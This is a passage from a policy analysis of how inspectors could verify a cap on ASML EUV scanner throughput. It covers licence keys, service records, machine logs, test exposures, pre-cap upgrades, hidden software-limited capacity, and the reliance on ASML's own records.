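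Software licences could show which speed options each scanner is allowed to use. ASML has published little about how it manages these options, so it is unclear how easily a customer could copy a licence key or move it to another machine. The agreement could require each key to be tied to one scanner's serial number and to expire unless ASML renews it. Expiry would be risky because a dispute or a technical fault could prevent renewal and stop production at a fab that had followed the rules.

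Each service visit should leave a record of the work and the parts. For certain military and explosives-detection equipment, the US repair exception requires exporters to record the item, the type of repair, its location, the recipient, and proof that the owner returned or destroyed the old part. A similar record would suit EUV scanners if it also included the scanner's speed before and after the visit. Inspectors could then look for mismatches, such as a new drive laser with no repair request to explain it.

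Machine logs offer a more direct check. According to an internal ASML presentation, first reported by Bloomberg and described in Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped*, EUV scanners communicate with ASML continuously, and the company can detect interruptions and abnormal activity. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* also mentions support engineers who use AI for machine diagnostics. ASML therefore already receives some of the necessary data, but it is unclear whether this includes the dose and exposure time of every production wafer.

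If the logs include those figures, inspectors could detect extra light without stopping the scanner. By the earlier formula, an NXE:3400C with a baseline of 135 wph should expose about 83 wph at 60 mJ/cm². If the logged rate is 95 wph, either the source is delivering about 19% more light than before or the overhead has fallen. Inspectors would have to allow for the number of fields on each wafer, which varies between products.

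Chipmakers would object to sharing such detailed logs, because doses and exposure times reveal how they make their chips. ASML could instead send inspectors a summary with each scanner's maximum source power and fastest standard cycle. Inspectors could verify the summary with occasional tests. Exposing two batches of 25 wafers, one at 30 mJ/cm² and one at 80 mJ/cm², would take about 20 minutes on an NXE:3800E, plus setup time.

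A dishonest owner might slow the scanner during the test and speed it up afterwards, so inspectors would need evidence from normal production. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose that chipmakers log every batch of wafers in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which regulators would compare with factory output and shipping data. Regulators could also use the ledger to check whether a fab was exposing more wafers than its recorded scanners could handle.

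### Upgrades bought before the cap starts

Any cap announced in advance would give chipmakers a reason to buy before it took effect. They already want to order scanners years ahead, but the long shortage they expect is enough to explain that. There is no public evidence that they are stockpiling upgrades because they expect a cap.

Upgrades would still be easier to rush than new scanners, as the 2025 campaign showed, and software upgrades could go even faster. If governments announced a freeze six months ahead, most of the scanners that could run at 230 wafers per hour might already be running at that rate when the freeze began.

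The agreement could prevent much of this by setting an earlier baseline date. If governments announced the freeze in January and it started in July, the baseline would be each scanner's speed in January. A chipmaker that installed an upgrade in March would have to reverse it in July or count it against its allowance. Reversing a software setting should be simple, but chipmakers that had already paid for the upgrade would probably demand compensation.

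A baseline would also make stored upgrade kits less useful, because installing one would not entitle the owner to run the scanner faster. The kits would still be useful if the agreement collapsed. Inspectors could limit them by keeping each fab's stock of spare parts at its normal level, as the US exception does for spares it has authorised.

### Scanners with unused capability

A scanner may already be capable of running faster than it does when it ships. If a cap had counted the first NXE:3800Es at their delivery speed of 195 wafers per hour, it would have missed a further 25 wafers per hour that each machine could reach.

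Under a cap measured in wafers per hour (wph), ASML could deliberately ship scanners with software limits below their physical capacity. Twenty scanners capable of 260 wph but limited to 230 would have a total of 600 wph of hidden capacity, more than two additional scanners would provide. A country that left the agreement might unlock that capacity in days, whereas new scanners would take much longer to build and install.

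The agreement could count each new scanner at the highest speed ASML has demonstrated on the same hardware. This would discourage large reserves of unused speed, but ASML often raises a scanner's limits only after gathering reliability data in the field, so neither the company nor the inspectors would necessarily know the true maximum at delivery. An agreement meant mainly to prevent a sudden breakout would need a safety margin or physical limits, such as a less powerful drive laser.

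### Relying on ASML's records

Most of these checks depend on information from one company, ASML, which earns money from upgrades. Doubts about that information are hard to settle, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that the US government believed an EUV scanner might be operating in China, according to Gore-Langton (2026), in *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*. ASML denied this and argued that the machine is so large, and needs such constant servicing, that nobody could move or run one without the company's knowledge. US officials produced no public evidence, and some accused ASML of acting in bad faith.

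The internal presentation that Tom's Hardware describes, part of ASML's defence, listed 314 EUV systems in operation and 26 retired ones, none of them in China. Outsiders can roughly check the total against the earlier estimate, which implies that ASML had shipped about 350 low-NA scanners by mid-2026, not counting the oldest models. Some of those would not have been running yet. But outsiders cannot use shipment figures to prove where each machine is, let alone how fast it runs.

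Inspectors would find it harder to confirm whether a scanner had been upgraded than to confirm where it was. They can see whether a 180-tonne scanner is in a building, but one that processes 230 wafers per hour may look the same as one that processes 220. ASML's engineers would also know much more about the machine than the inspectors would.

The agreement should therefore collect some evidence that does not come from ASML. Zeiss could report its deliveries of projection optics, and customs records could show shipments of large parts, but neither would reveal a software upgrade. To detect one, inspectors would need their own test wafers and the chipmaker's production records. They would also have to hire people who know the scanners well enough to notice when the test results and the records do not match.
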